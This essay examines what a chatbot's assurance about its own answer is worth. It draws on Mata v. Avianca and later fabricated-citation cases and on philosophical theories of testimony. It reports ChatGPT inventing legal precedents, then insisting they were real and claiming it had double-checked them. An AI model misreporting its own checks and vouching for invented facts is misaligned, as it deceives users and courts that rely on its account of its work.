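# What a language model's assurance about its own answers is worth

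## What it is for a language model to vouch for its own answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their answers are fluent but sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer can read just like a right one. A user who doubts an answer can ask the chatbot whether it is sure, and it will usually say something further, such as that the answer is correct, that it is 95% confident, or that it has checked. A model that makes such a statement vouches for its answer. How much the statement should change the user's confidence in the answer depends partly on how these systems behave, which researchers can measure, and partly on what anyone gains by taking another's word, an old question in philosophy.

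The best-known example comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit in which Roberto Mata claimed that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador. The airline asked the court to dismiss the suit as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, looked for precedents on ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He typed requests such as "show me more cases", and Judge Castel found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that the chatbot "complied by making them up". A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting brief and filed it on March 1, 2023.

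Screenshots that Schwartz later gave the court show him asking ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* was one of the precedents in the brief. ChatGPT responded, in Judge Castel's summary, that it had supplied "real" authorities that could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis and in the Federal Reporter, the series that publishes federal appeals decisions. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the ruling was not authentic. The lawyers eventually acknowledged that ChatGPT had generated six of their cases, and Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

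How the replies affected Schwartz is less clear than most retellings suggest, because he gave two accounts. In his *Affidavit* (2023), sworn in May, he stated that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability" of its content, which suggested that he had asked early and that the answer had misled him. In June he declared that he had asked only after the court's order of May 4, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was fake, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion. Castel took the shift as a sign of bad faith, so the case is poor evidence that ChatGPT's assurance caused the filing. Together, though, the accounts illustrate how the same words would reassure a reader who thinks ChatGPT is a search engine but alarm one who has just learned that a federal court cannot find the case.

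People still ask chatbots whether legal citations are real. In *Mavundla*, a South African case of January 2025, a court found that many authorities cited in a notice of appeal were in no recognised legal database. According to a digest by the law firm Michalsons, the judge asked ChatGPT about one of them, and it wrongly confirmed that the case existed and supplied details. A month later the lawyer Craig Ball ran a fuller test with eight non-existent cases, and eDiscovery Today (2025) reports that ChatGPT vouched for all eight. One reply, about a supposed challenge by Wyoming to the federal Department of Energy, referred to "the limited summaries available" and remarked that the exact text was hard to locate. The reply was cautious only about what the court had held, not about whether the case existed.

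Other lawyers have tried using a second AI tool to check for errors. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association lists a Texas case of November 2024 in which counsel ran an AI-written brief through LexisAI, which missed the invented cases. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, decided in New York in February 2026, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. Counsel told the court that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. Failla, in *Opinion and Order*, disbelieved much of his account and entered default judgment against his client. These cases show that even a different system, which might have made different mistakes, can miss the original ones, though strictly neither case involves a model vouching for its own answer.

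Court records can't show how often any of this happens. The fullest list is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It had 1,455 decisions involving AI-invented material by May 17, 2026, and the software vendor Vaquill reported 2,184 in October. But the database covers all such decisions, whether or not anyone asked a model to confirm its work. It also leaves out successes, because a lawyer who asked ChatGPT about a real case and got a correct "yes" would have had no reason to explain that to a judge. Ball's test has a similar gap because all eight cases were fake. It shows that ChatGPT confirmed false citations, but not whether it would have confirmed real ones more readily.

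### Five kinds of vouch

ChatGPT's replies to Schwartz ran together several things that are worth pulling apart, because they make different claims.

The simplest way to vouch for an answer is to repeat it. "Yes, it is a real case" claims nothing beyond the first answer, since citing a case ordinarily presents it as real. Repetition can still be informative among people, because asking "is that right?" gives someone who was guessing a chance to back down, and they may well take it. But it is informative only if the speaker would have been less likely to repeat the claim had it been false.

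A statement of certainty ("I'm sure", "definitely") is, at least on its face, about the speaker, so "I'm sure *Varghese* is a real case" describes the speaker's state of mind rather than the law reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) counts "I am pretty (very) sure that p" as a guarded statement, weaker than flatly saying that p, and notes that speakers who qualify their claims this way risk less blame if they are wrong. If the case does not exist, the flat statement is false, but a person who said "I'm sure" may have accurately reported a mistaken state of mind. People still hear "I'm sure" as added assurance, probably rightly, because most speakers reserve it for things they have better grounds for. With a language model, it is much less clear what state the sentence would report, or whether the model uses it selectively at all.

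"I'm 95% confident" is more specific than "I'm sure" because it excludes both 60% and 99.9%, while "I'm sure" is compatible with a wide range. The number can also be tested in a way that the looser phrase cannot. A single wrong answer does not refute it, since a speaker who is right 95 times in 100 is still wrong five times. But if a model attaches "95%" to a thousand answers and only seven hundred are right, the numbers are misleading. The person given the number usually cannot run this test, because they have asked only one question.

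When a model reports that it has checked its answer, it is claiming that a search or rereading took place and supported the answer. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT for its source, the reply, as both the AI Incident Database and Mondaq reproduce it, apologised for earlier confusion and continued, "Upon double-checking, I found". If such a report is true, it is far more useful than repeating the answer, because it adds evidence. But a model can report a check it never made, even when the citation is correct. Here, no real search of Westlaw or LexisNexis could have found *Varghese*, because the case did not exist. The most useful part of the reply was its mention of those two databases, because Schwartz could search them himself instead of relying on the model's word.

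A speaker who gives a guarantee ("you can rely on this", "I stand behind it") accepts the blame or the consequences if the statement is false, but adds no facts about the case or the evidence. American courts formalize this in Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who files a brief certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and a court can punish a lawyer who certifies falsely. LoDuca gave this guarantee for the *Mata* brief, and declared its contents true under penalty of perjury, without having read any of the cases it cited. He relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, and Schwartz relied on excerpts from ChatGPT, so the guarantee was formally complete but no check supported it.

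Real replies mix these kinds of assurance freely. A mixed reply can sound like a single assurance, with its strongest part making the whole seem more credible. If a model says "I've double-checked and I'm confident this is correct" without having checked, it has only repeated its answer and said it is certain.

### Testimony, assertion and warrant

Philosophers study the general case under the name of testimony. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, testimony happens whenever one person tells something to someone else, and most of what anyone believes about history, geography or their own date of birth rests on it. People usually testify by assertion, which means putting something forward as true. Some ways of getting someone to believe something don't count as telling them. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows from Kant, I pack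 a suitcase in front of you so that you will think I am leaving town. I have given you misleading evidence without telling you anything. If I say "I am leaving town", I invite you to believe me and take on responsibility for its being true. Whether a chatbot's output can be assertion in this full sense is open to dispute. Some philosophers think the answer matters a good deal, because on their view the fact that the speaker takes responsibility is part of the reason to believe.

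We also need the term warrant, which means whatever makes it reasonable to think that something is true. Comfort, convenience and politeness can lead people to accept an assurance, but they don't provide warrant. A belief can have warrant and still be false, as when someone looks up a date in a careful reference book and finds the one misprint. A lucky guess has no warrant, even though it is true.

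The philosophical literature mostly deals with a simpler situation than Schwartz's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy builds its core cases around one speaker and one sentence, because several speakers might corroborate one another and a hearer might draw support from how well several sentences fit together. A vouch is another sentence from the same speaker, so it can add at most the second kind of support, and a single source can easily produce statements that fit together even when they are false. The fake opinions in *Mata* fit together well. *Varghese* quoted other invented decisions as precedent, and another invention, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, quoted itself.

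### Why the vouch and the answer have a common source

The way a chat model vouches for its answers follows from how developers build it. They start with a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and train it on an enormous body of text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and training adjusts the numbers to make the one that actually follows more probable. The trained network can continue almost any text plausibly. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on sample conversations and then on rewards. People compare candidate replies, or an automatic grader scores them, and training adjusts the same numbers to make the kinds of reply that score well more likely. The finished model answers a question by extending the conversation fragment by fragment. When the user then types "are you sure?",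 the model uses the same numbers to extend the conversation again, which now includes its first answer.

So the second reply comes from the same model as the first, not from an independent observer. Whatever gap or quirk in the training led the model to invent *Varghese* is still there when it is asked about the citation, which is now part of the text it is continuing. The vouch isn't worthless, though, because the network may well carry some information about which of its answers are unreliable, and a direct question might draw that information out where the original request did not. Many current assistants can also search the web or run a program before they reply, and if they do so before vouching, they have information from outside the model to check the answer against. But the words "I'm sure" look the same whether or not either of these happened in a given conversation.

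### What the vouch adds

The worth of a vouch is easily confused with the credibility of the answer. Before the model vouches for an answer, a user may already have given it the credence it deserves, based on the topic, the model's general record and how plausible the answer sounds. The worth of the vouch is how much more warrant, if any, it then gives the user for the answer.

How often a model's answers are right is separate from how much its assurances help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right about capital cities 99 times in 100 and says "yes, I'm sure" every time anyone asks. Its answers about capitals deserve belief, but its assurances add nothing to them. Now suppose a model is right about obscure legal citations only half the time but, when asked, confirms nearly all the real ones and withdraws nearly all the fakes. Nobody should rely on its first answer,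 but its assurance would be very useful. A general finding that models have become more accurate therefore doesn't show that their assurances are worth more.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a default rule for testimony, under which it is correct, in normal conditions, to accept what a speaker asserts unless one has special reasons to object. If such a rule covers chatbots, which is far from certain, a user with no particular doubt can accept the first answer without asking the model to vouch for it. People tend to ask "are you sure?" when they have found a special reason to object, and the vouch then has to outweigh that reason. According to Schwartz's June account, by the time he asked his question, Avianca's lawyers, the court and Schwartz himself had all searched for *Varghese* without success. The reply that it "does indeed exist" contradicted those searches and did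 not explain why they had failed.

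## The view that giving one's word is a reason to believe

Some philosophers hold the assurance view, on which a speaker who tells you something and takes responsibility for its truth gives you a reason to believe it that is not merely evidence that the speaker is usually right. If so, vouching for an answer could be worth something even when it adds no new facts, because the speaker would be taking more responsibility for the answer than before.

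The idea goes back to J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who studied what people do by saying things. In *Other Minds* (1946), he compared "I know" with "I promise". If I tell friends "I fully intend to come", I report an intention and they rely on it at their own risk, whereas "I promise" gives them a right to rely on it. Austin held that "I know" differs from "I'm sure" in much the same way. When I say "I know", in his words, "I give others my word". I don't describe a state of mind stronger than being quite sure, since nothing on that scale is stronger. Anyone I say it to may then claim to know too, at second hand, and if I said it lightly I may be to blame for the trouble they get into. If I say only that I'm sure, the decision to rely on me is theirs.

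So "I'm sure", the phrase that doubtful users usually ask for, is weaker than "I know" on Austin's account. To say "I know", a speaker must also be in a position to know, and feeling certain is not enough. Speakers don't have to be infallible, but they shouldn't say "I know" if they have a concrete reason to think they may be mistaken this time. Without the right standing, saying "I know" may not even count as giving one's word. Similarly, if a man with no authority over me says "I order you to leave", he hasn't, in a sense, ordered me to do anything.

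Austin did not explain how any of this gives the hearer warrant. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, sets out an obvious objection before defending him. You often don't know what my grounds are, so they can hardly become yours. You might reason instead that I am generally right when I claim to know this sort of thing. But then your warrant comes from whatever makes you think I am reliable, and my giving you my word only prompted you to think of it.

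In an early version of the view, Angus Ross argued in 1986 that a hearer's right to believe a statement "stems directly from the speaker's responsibility for its truth", and that nobody can accuse a hearer who uses that right of carelessness. *Retraction and Testimonial Justification*, a later critique of the view, quotes him. Moran developed the idea in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), arguing that a speaker who openly tells someone something assumes responsibility for its truth, and thereby makes the utterance a reason to believe what was said. Hinchman describes the same act as an invitation to trust. Benjamin McMyler's 2011 version, as Nickel summarises it in *Assurance views of testimony*, ties the reason most closely to the two people involved. The speaker gives the reason to a hearer, who has to recognise the speaker's authority. Someone who merely overhears can't claim it,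 just as overhearing a promise gives nobody the right to demand that the speaker keep it.

### Statements and planted clues

Moran's argument against treating testimony as evidence starts from the fact that people choose what to say. If I draw a conclusion from a footprint or a cigarette butt in an ashtray, and then learn that somebody left it there so that I would draw that conclusion, I stop relying on it. But every statement is deliberate in this way, and hearers know it. If statements worked as clues do, we ought to distrust them all once we notice that the speaker wants us to believe them. We don't, so Moran concludes that telling gives a different kind of reason, which exists because the speaker freely and openly chose to give it. He adds that if speech mattered only as a sign of what people believe, mind-reading would be better, because it would leave no room for lies.

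Graham (2020), reviewing the book in which Moran expanded the argument, is not persuaded. Graham argues that we can learn many of a person's beliefs only through speech. An observer with enough time could discover that Moran likes Proust by watching him read, but could not discover what he thinks about testimony that way. Graham also argues that deliberately produced evidence is not always suspect. The planted footprint seems fraudulent because we imagine somebody framing an innocent man, and we would not react that way if someone had produced the evidence for our benefit. For example, someone who believes that God produced all the evidence for the laws of nature so that people could read God's thoughts has no reason to think the evidence is fraudulent.

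Graham's reply seems right, so voluntariness alone can't establish the assurance view. The footprint example still shows that when a sign is deliberate, the hearer needs some idea of why the speaker is producing it. A speaker who vouches for a claim gives one reassuring answer by openly accepting responsibility for it, though a long record of honesty would be another.

Some of the dispute is also about words. *Retraction and Testimonial Justification* points out that Ross and Moran, unlike their opponents, use "evidence" only for things whose force doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. On its reading, the substantive disagreement is over how the speaker's responsibility supports the hearer's belief. Ross and Moran hold that, if we can presume the speaker's knowledge and sincerity, the hearer's right to hold the speaker to the statement is itself the hearer's warrant. Their opponents can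 agree that the right exists and matters, but only as one more sign that the statement is true.

### Telling someone, and saying it in front of them

Hinchman argues from ordinary manners that telling is more than producing a sign. Suppose a man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him it is noon. If he thinks her watch runs fast, he can decline to believe her without offence. But if he treats her words as no reason at all to believe it is noon, he slights her. If he had overheard her telling somebody else, he could have ignored the remark without slighting anyone. Hinchman explains the difference by saying that a speaker invites the person she is telling to trust her, but doesn't invite someone who overhears.

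He turns this into a definition. A speaker sincerely tells a hearer that something is so when the hearer recognises three intentions behind the assertion. The speaker intends the hearer to gain access to a prima facie reason to believe it, meaning one that holds unless something defeats it. The speaker also intends the hearer to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to be what directly gives the hearer access to the reason. The speaker can tell the hearer something without convincing them, and even if they don't accept the invitation, but only a hearer who trusts the speaker acquires the reason.

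People can also assert something without inviting the listener to trust them. In one of Hinchman's examples, Stephen thinks that his partner Anna has been cruel to her mother, but expects a row if he tells her so. He muses aloud, as if to himself, that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel, and so avoids having to defend the charge. In another, you correct someone who thinks that the Liar Paradox comes from St Paul. You say that philosophers discussed it much earlier, add "don't take my word for it", and name the ancient book in which to look it up. This reinforces your claim while withdrawing the invitation to trust you. A listener who wants the truth about the paradox may well prefer the reference to a personal assurance, which is a first sign that the reason Hinchman describes isn't always the best one to have.

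### Passing the buck

Much of the assurance view's appeal comes from what happens when someone challenges a belief based on testimony. In Nickel's example, I wonder whether Shakespeare's diaries are in the library, and my friend Frost tells me they are not. If Macy asks me to justify this belief, I can say that Frost told me instead of searching the catalogue and the shelves, and Macy can then ask Frost. If Frost has no good grounds, I am not the only one who deserves criticism. If Frost got the information from someone else, Macy may need to ask that person. Philosophers call this passing the buck.

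McMyler argues that the evidential view can't explain how a speaker can become responsible for justifying a hearer's belief. If Frost's statement were only a piece of evidence that I had found and weighed, I would have to defend the conclusion myself. Someone who relies on a faulty thermometer can explain the mistake by pointing to the thermometer, but can't make it responsible for justifying the belief. Frost can take on that responsibility, and on McMyler's view did so by telling me.

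That explains who has to answer the challenge, but it is less clear why having someone answerable should make the belief more likely to be true. Nickel reports a suggestion, drawn from the philosophers Paul Faulkner and Sanford Goldberg, that speakers who know they may have to answer for a claim take care to make only well-supported ones, and that hearers gain extra warrant because they can work this out. The suggestion is plausible for people with reputations to protect, but it treats answerability as valuable because it makes speakers more reliable, which a supporter of the evidential view could accept.

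Hinchman gives the speaker's reasons a more modest role. The hearer's warrant comes from reasonable trust, not from reasons the speaker might later produce. But being able and willing to produce them shows that the speaker is reliable, and failing to produce them suggests that the trust was a mistake. In everyday cases a brief reason is usually enough, such as "I just looked" when I have told you that it is raining. The right to pass a question back gives a belief little support if nobody further back can answer it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, LoDuca could pass questions to Schwartz, and Schwartz could pass them to ChatGPT, which had no cases to produce.

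### Assurance as a way to close a question

Krista Lawlor, in a 2013 book that Nickel discusses, distinguishes assuring from merely asserting by what each commits the speaker to. A committee chair who states that a federal stimulus package will reduce unemployment expects disagreement and isn't trying to settle the matter. Nor is a student trying to settle a question by answering it on an exam, however confidently. Someone who gives an assurance, which Lawlor identifies with saying "I know", does aim to settle the matter, at least for the time being, and guarantees the claim against every reasonable alternative. Roughly, a reasonable alternative is a possible situation that would make the claim false, that the observed evidence doesn't obviously exclude, and that reasonable people in the circumstances would have in mind.

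Lawlor takes no position on whether assurance gives hearers a special kind of warrant, but her definition is useful for judging assurances because it makes the required strength depend on what is in doubt. When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real, the possibility to rule out was that ChatGPT had made the case up. A reply could count as an assurance in Lawlor's sense only if it guaranteed against that possibility, which more detail about the court's supposed holding would not have done.

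Nickel borrows another of her examples to ask what an assurance adds to the speaker's belief. Henrik wonders whether the leftovers in the refrigerator are still edible. Perhaps he has a poor sense of smell and can't tell without taking a bite. Serena assures him that they are fine. For Henrik to know this from her word, he needs some reason to trust her, and she must be honest and competent to judge leftovers. The assurance itself can then seem to add nothing, because his trust and her trustworthiness seem enough to explain how he knows.

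Nickel changes the case. Serena says nothing, but Henrik has a brain-wave detector, which accurately shows him that she is looking at the same food and believes it is edible. He still trusts her, and she is still trustworthy, but he may not be able to conclude that the food is safe for him. He might have had food poisoning recently and want stronger evidence than she would seek for herself. When Serena speaks to him, she can take this into account and assure him only if the food meets his standard, whereas the detector shows what she believes by her own. If Serena is instead the fussier of the two, she might properly assure Henrik that the food is edible by his standard while not quite believing it by hers.

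The idea behind this view comes from Hinchman, who illustrates it with a bowl of snacks in *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?* (2012). I dislike nuts, so I look the bowl over, conclude that it has none and take a handful. You ask me whether it contains nuts. I am about to say no, but then I remember your nut allergy and say "I can't say" instead. My evidence is good enough for me to believe that the bowl has no nuts, but not good enough for you. Hinchman therefore requires two sorts of reliability from anyone who tells us things. They must tend to say what is true, and to speak only when the hearer could reasonably stop asking, given what is at stake for the hearer. He calls the second sort "closure-conducive" reliability.

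This is the strongest part of the case for assurance, because it identifies something that a well-judged assurance gives and a report of the speaker's belief doesn't. But that something may still be evidence. If Serena adjusts her assurances to Henrik's standard, then her saying "they're fine" indicates that the food has passed a stricter test, and Henrik could treat it as a more informative reading than the detector's. Hinchman would answer that the adjustment belongs to a relation between two people, in which she responds to his needs as his. But her use of the stricter test is what protects Henrik from food poisoning.

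### What responsibility leaves out

If Serena has not looked in the container, her saying "I guarantee it" does not help Henrik with the leftovers. Nickel concedes that adding a verbal guarantee does not improve a hearer's position, since the speaker could be lying, careless or incompetent. Everyone who defends the assurance view has to deal with this problem.

In *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Schmitt reconstructs Moran as dividing the question into two tiers. On this reading, assurance makes the speaker's words a reason to believe, but whether that reason is a good one depends on background conditions, such as whether the speaker is sincere and has taken proper care to get the matter right. Moran's example is an overheard remark about the rain in Spain. The speaker's reliability about Spanish weather matters only once you know that they are making a claim about it, not just reciting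 a familiar line.

The two tiers keep the view from recommending belief in careless guarantees, but they also reduce what assurance contributes. Whenever the hearer has a good reason to believe, it is good because the speaker was sincere and careful, and a speaker can be both without giving any special assurance.

Schmitt denies that assurance supplies even the first tier. He first argues against the idea that a hearer gains a reason to believe by accepting an invitation to trust. If you accept my invitation to dinner, you have a reason to come, but a serious threat to harm you if you do can outweigh it. A threat can also outweigh the reason you gain by accepting my invitation to trust me. But a threat has no bearing on whether what I told you is true, so it can't outweigh a reason for thinking it true. Accepting the invitation must therefore have given you a practical reason to go along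 with me, not warrant.

His second objection is to treating a speaker's offer to take responsibility as a reason to believe. By the time I finish speaking, I have either been careful or not, and you cannot change that. All I can still offer is to accept the consequences if my carelessness comes to light. But I could make the same offer after flipping a coin to decide what you should believe. You might be glad of the compensation, but the belief would be no more likely to be true.

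The comparison with promising, which Austin introduced, also has problems. A promise binds me even if I was unwise to make it, but Moran accepts that an assurance gives a good reason to believe only if the speaker met the background conditions. Schmitt also observes that the most tepid promise commits the speaker as firmly as the most emphatic one. A firmer assurance, however, is a better reason to believe, other things being equal, as we would expect if firmness were a sign of how good the speaker's grounds are.

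Schmitt thinks assurance still has some value. A speaker's willingness to take responsibility indicates confidence, and confidence weakly indicates truth. The practice also encourages speakers to be cautious about what they assure people of. These benefits could exist even if the assurance view were wrong, but they depend on speakers having something to lose and holding back when they are unsure.

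Hinchman makes the speaker's reliability a requirement. He compares trusting a speaker with trusting your memory. If you remember eating cereal this morning, you can reasonably believe that you did without first gathering evidence that your memory is sound, though it does have to be sound. In the same way, a hearer needs no evidence that the speaker is reliable, but trust gives no warrant if the speaker is untrustworthy on the subject, or if there is good evidence of this that the hearer ought to have. Hinchman thinks that some other theories ask too much by requiring evidence of reliability, since hearers could then rely on the evidence and wouldn't need to trust anybody. He thinks the rest ask too little, because they let hearers take the word of a hopeless source.

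Hinchman also denies that trust by itself gives the hearer a reason to believe. Faulkner had argued that trusting people gives them a reason to be truthful, so the hearer's trust counts as evidence for what they say. Hinchman replies that you might have to hold a clock's cord at a precise angle to keep it running, but your grip on the cord doesn't tell you the time. Trust may make a speaker reliable, but then your reason to believe them is their reliability. Hoping for an honest answer doesn't make the answer more credible if the hope has no effect on the speaker.

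### The eavesdropper

Jennifer Lackey, a leading critic of the assurance view, imagines two hearers who differ only in that the speaker is addressing one of them. Ben tells Kate at the office that their boss is having an affair with an intern. He is right and has excellent grounds. Earl overhears them, unnoticed. Kate and Earl know the same things about Ben's reliability, and neither has any reason to doubt him. Ben has assured only Kate, so if his assurance gives her a special kind of warrant, she should have something that Earl lacks. But Earl seems to have just as good a reason to believe the story.

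Defenders reply that Kate and Earl do differ. Ben could feel slighted if Kate refused to believe him, and Kate would have a special right to resent him if he turned out to be untrustworthy. Schmitt accepts that such differences exist but thinks they have no bearing on whether what Ben said is true. Nickel (2013) thinks rules about assertion and privacy explain the differences better. Because the conversation was none of Earl's business, he may be in no position to demand that Ben justify himself, but he may still have all the warrant he needs to believe what Ben said.

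Moran allows that an eavesdropper also gets a reason to believe Ben, but says that this reason exists only because Ben assured someone. Graham offers an analogy on Moran's behalf. Only the police can enforce a speed limit, but other drivers can also expect most people to keep roughly to it because the police might stop them. Similarly, only Kate can hold Ben to what he said, but Earl can see that Ben has exposed himself to her complaints and infer that he probably has good grounds. This account of Earl's position is sensible, but it relies on an inference from Ben's incentives, so it is hard to see what reason remains that isn't evidence.

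People disagree about what speakers owe to eavesdroppers, so *Retraction and Testimonial Justification* looks for a clearer case, in which the speaker no longer has any responsibility. A speaker can take back a statement without saying that it was false or giving a reason, and the hearer can then no longer hold the speaker to it. If the hearer's warrant were simply the speaker's responsibility, it should disappear at the same moment. The paper argues that the hearer's belief can keep its ordinary justification after the speaker's commitment has lapsed. This fits the usual view of evidence, which continues to support a conclusion even if the person who supplied it no longer wants it to.

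The eavesdropper case also applies to a chatbot. A colleague who later reads the user's conversation sees the same answer and the same "yes, I'm sure." If the user should believe the answer because the chatbot vouched for it, it is hard to see why the colleague should believe it less.

### A trusted fraud

Joseph Shieber states the general complaint behind many of these objections. In his view, a theory of testimony should serve the Adequacy Goal of making it as likely as possible that hearers believe something only if it is true. Nickel thinks this is too strict, because the surest way to achieve it would be to believe nothing anyone says. Nickel's milder version is that, since we have to rely on other people, we should do so in ways that reliably produce true beliefs. The worry is that accepting assurances does not reliably do this.

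Nickel argues the point with the case of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and the dean of his school. In 2011 it emerged that Stapel had based much of his scientific work on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students who worked with him but had no part in the fraud plainly believed much of what he told them, without making the checks that would have exposed him. They had the usual grounds for trust, since he was highly trained and experienced, journals had vetted his work, and he had a reputation to defend.

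Hinchman's conditions allow the reply that Stapel was not reliable about his data, so even blameless trust in him may have produced no warrant. But this is little help to Stapel's colleagues, who could not have told from his assurances whether their trust was warranted. The case doesn't clearly support the evidential view either, since training, peer review and reputation are all evidence, and they also suggested that he could be trusted.

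The two views differ over the remedy. A supporter of the evidential view can tell the colleagues to collect more evidence, for instance by going through the raw data. For Hinchman, someone who sets out to assess whether a speaker is reliable has stepped outside the relation of trust and is no longer taking the speaker's word. Nickel concludes that in demanding settings such as science, warranted reliance on testimony has to include substantial independent checks, which leave assurance with a much smaller role. Court filings are surely another such setting, since a lawyer who looks up a citation before filing and finds the case in Westlaw no longer needs anyone's word that it exists.

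### What a speaker would have to do

Moran and Hinchman's repairs make the assurance view much more demanding than the slogan that giving one's word gives a reason to believe. Vouching for a claim adds warrant only if all of the following conditions hold.

1. The speaker puts the answer forward as true and invites the hearer to rely on it. Thinking aloud or reciting a line is not enough.
2. The speaker takes responsibility for the answer. The hearer can send challenges back, the speaker can meet them with reasons, and the speaker is open to blame if the answer is false. Whether anyone does this when a chatbot vouches is a question of its own.
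3. The speaker is sincere, has taken proper care and is in fact reliable on this subject. There must also be no good evidence to the contrary that the hearer ought to have.
4. The speaker has judged the answer by the hearer's standard, given what the hearer stands to lose, and can rule out the particular possibility that made the hearer ask.
5. The speaker does more in vouching than in giving the original answer.

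The last condition follows from the difference between an answer and a vouch. If the first answer already met the other four conditions, the hearer had the speaker's word from the start, and hearing it again adds nothing. A vouch can add something when the first answer was casual. Suppose a host glances at the bowl and says "no nuts", and a guest mentions an allergy and asks whether the host is sure. If the host fetches the packet, reads the ingredients and says "yes, I'm sure", the guest has much better reason to believe the answer. If the host says the same words without getting up, the guest has a firmer promise, but it still rests on the same glance.

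## The view that a vouch is evidence like any other

Supporters of the evidential view treat a speaker's word as one more piece of evidence, which deserves as much weight as its track record supports. They would say a guest with a nut allergy should prefer a host who reads the packet before saying "yes, I'm sure". People who have just read a list of ingredients are rarely wrong about it, so their "yes" is good evidence that the snacks are safe.

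David Hume gave an early statement of the view in 1748. He held that our confidence in witnesses rests only on our observation of people's general truthfulness and of "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. The encyclopedia lays out the reasoning as follows. Someone tells me something, and that person, or people like them, have generally been reliable when they said things of this sort. I infer that they are probably reliable now, and from this that what they say is true. Philosophers call the position reductionism because it reduces the warrant for believing testimony to the warrant for trusting observation, memory and inference.

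In *On Testimony*, an interview with Marshall, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey explains two versions of reductionism. Global reductionism requires the hearer to have reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionism requires reasons to accept the particular report. The local version has more supporters, and it is the one that matters for vouching, because learning that most of what people say is true doesn't help a lawyer who has doubts about *Varghese*.

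Thomas Reid argued against Hume that children trust others before they have any experience to reason from. If trust came from experience, it would grow with age, but it is strongest in childhood. This is a good objection to Hume's account of how trust begins, and few philosophers now defend Hume's position in full. The objection has less force for an adult who has begun to doubt a chatbot's citation and wants to know whether "yes, I'm sure" should settle the doubt.

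Lackey thinks hearers do need positive reasons to believe what they are told. In her example, a walker sees an alien drop what looks like a diary in English, and reads in it that tigers have eaten some of the inhabitants of the writer's planet. The claim is true and the diary is reliable. But the walker has no idea whether aliens are honest, whether their "diaries" are fiction, or whether their sign for "not" means what ours does, so Lackey concludes that it would be irrational to believe the diary. We know more about human speakers, and can go by the setting (an astronomy lecture or an astrology one), the kind of report (the time of day or a UFO sighting) and the kind of speaker (an accountant on tax or a politician on an opponent). Chatbot users can collect similar knowledge about answers. But vouches are a separate kind of report, so someone who knows how good a model is at tax law may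 still know nothing about how reliable its "I'm sure" is.

### Learning from someone who doesn't believe it

Lackey's best-known case is a schoolteacher whom Faulkner (2009), in *Review, Lackey, "Learning from Words"*, calls Stella. Stella is a devout creationist who rejects the theory of evolution, but she researches it carefully for her biology lessons and reliably tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils come to know this, although Stella neither knows nor believes it. Lackey infers that "we learn from one another's words", not from one another's knowledge. On her statement view, a speaker has to be reliable in what she says, whatever she believes. If that is right, a user can learn from a chatbot without first deciding whether it believes anything.

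She takes the point further with Bertha, the "consistent liar". A brain lesion makes Bertha mistake each animal in a certain series for the next one. Surgery then gives her a tendency to lie by naming the animal before the one she thinks she saw, so her reports about these animals are all correct even though every one is a lie.

Faulkner replies that Stella passes on what other people know, so the pupils still get their knowledge from someone earlier in the chain who has it, though not from Stella. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, note that critics have raised this objection to the case. The objection applies differently to a model's answers and its vouches. When a chatbot states that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, biologists who knew this wrote some of the text that shaped its output. When it adds "yes, I'm sure that's right", none of those biologists knew anything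 about the answer it had just given, because that answer did not exist when they wrote. If the "yes" does more than repeat the answer, its value has to come from how reliably it accompanies right answers. The statement view allows for that, unlike a theory on which testimony only passes on existing knowledge.

Lackey does not count herself a reductionist. Suppose a trustworthy friend tells Fred that a certain woman is an expert on birds, and the woman tells him that albatrosses have the largest wingspan of any wild bird. Fred has excellent reasons to believe her, but the friend is mistaken about her expertise, and she got the fact right by wishful thinking. Lackey denies that Fred has warrant, so she requires that speakers actually be reliable, as well as that the evidence support their reliability. Faulkner thinks a reductionist can simply add that requirement, which would make Lackey's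 own position a sophisticated form of reductionism. He seems to be right, but the same problem arises either way. Someone who trusts a chatbot's "I'm sure" because a well-informed colleague recommends doing so has a good reason, but it is no help if the colleague is wrong about this.

### Instruments and their makers

If the speaker's beliefs don't matter, the natural comparison is with an instrument. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) quotes Sanford Goldberg's definition of an instrument-based belief as one "formed through reliance on an instrument's output". It also sets out Ernest Sosa's account of what warrants such beliefs. On that account, we may trust our senses by default, but we need a rational basis for trusting an instrument, which we get by induction from its correct readings.

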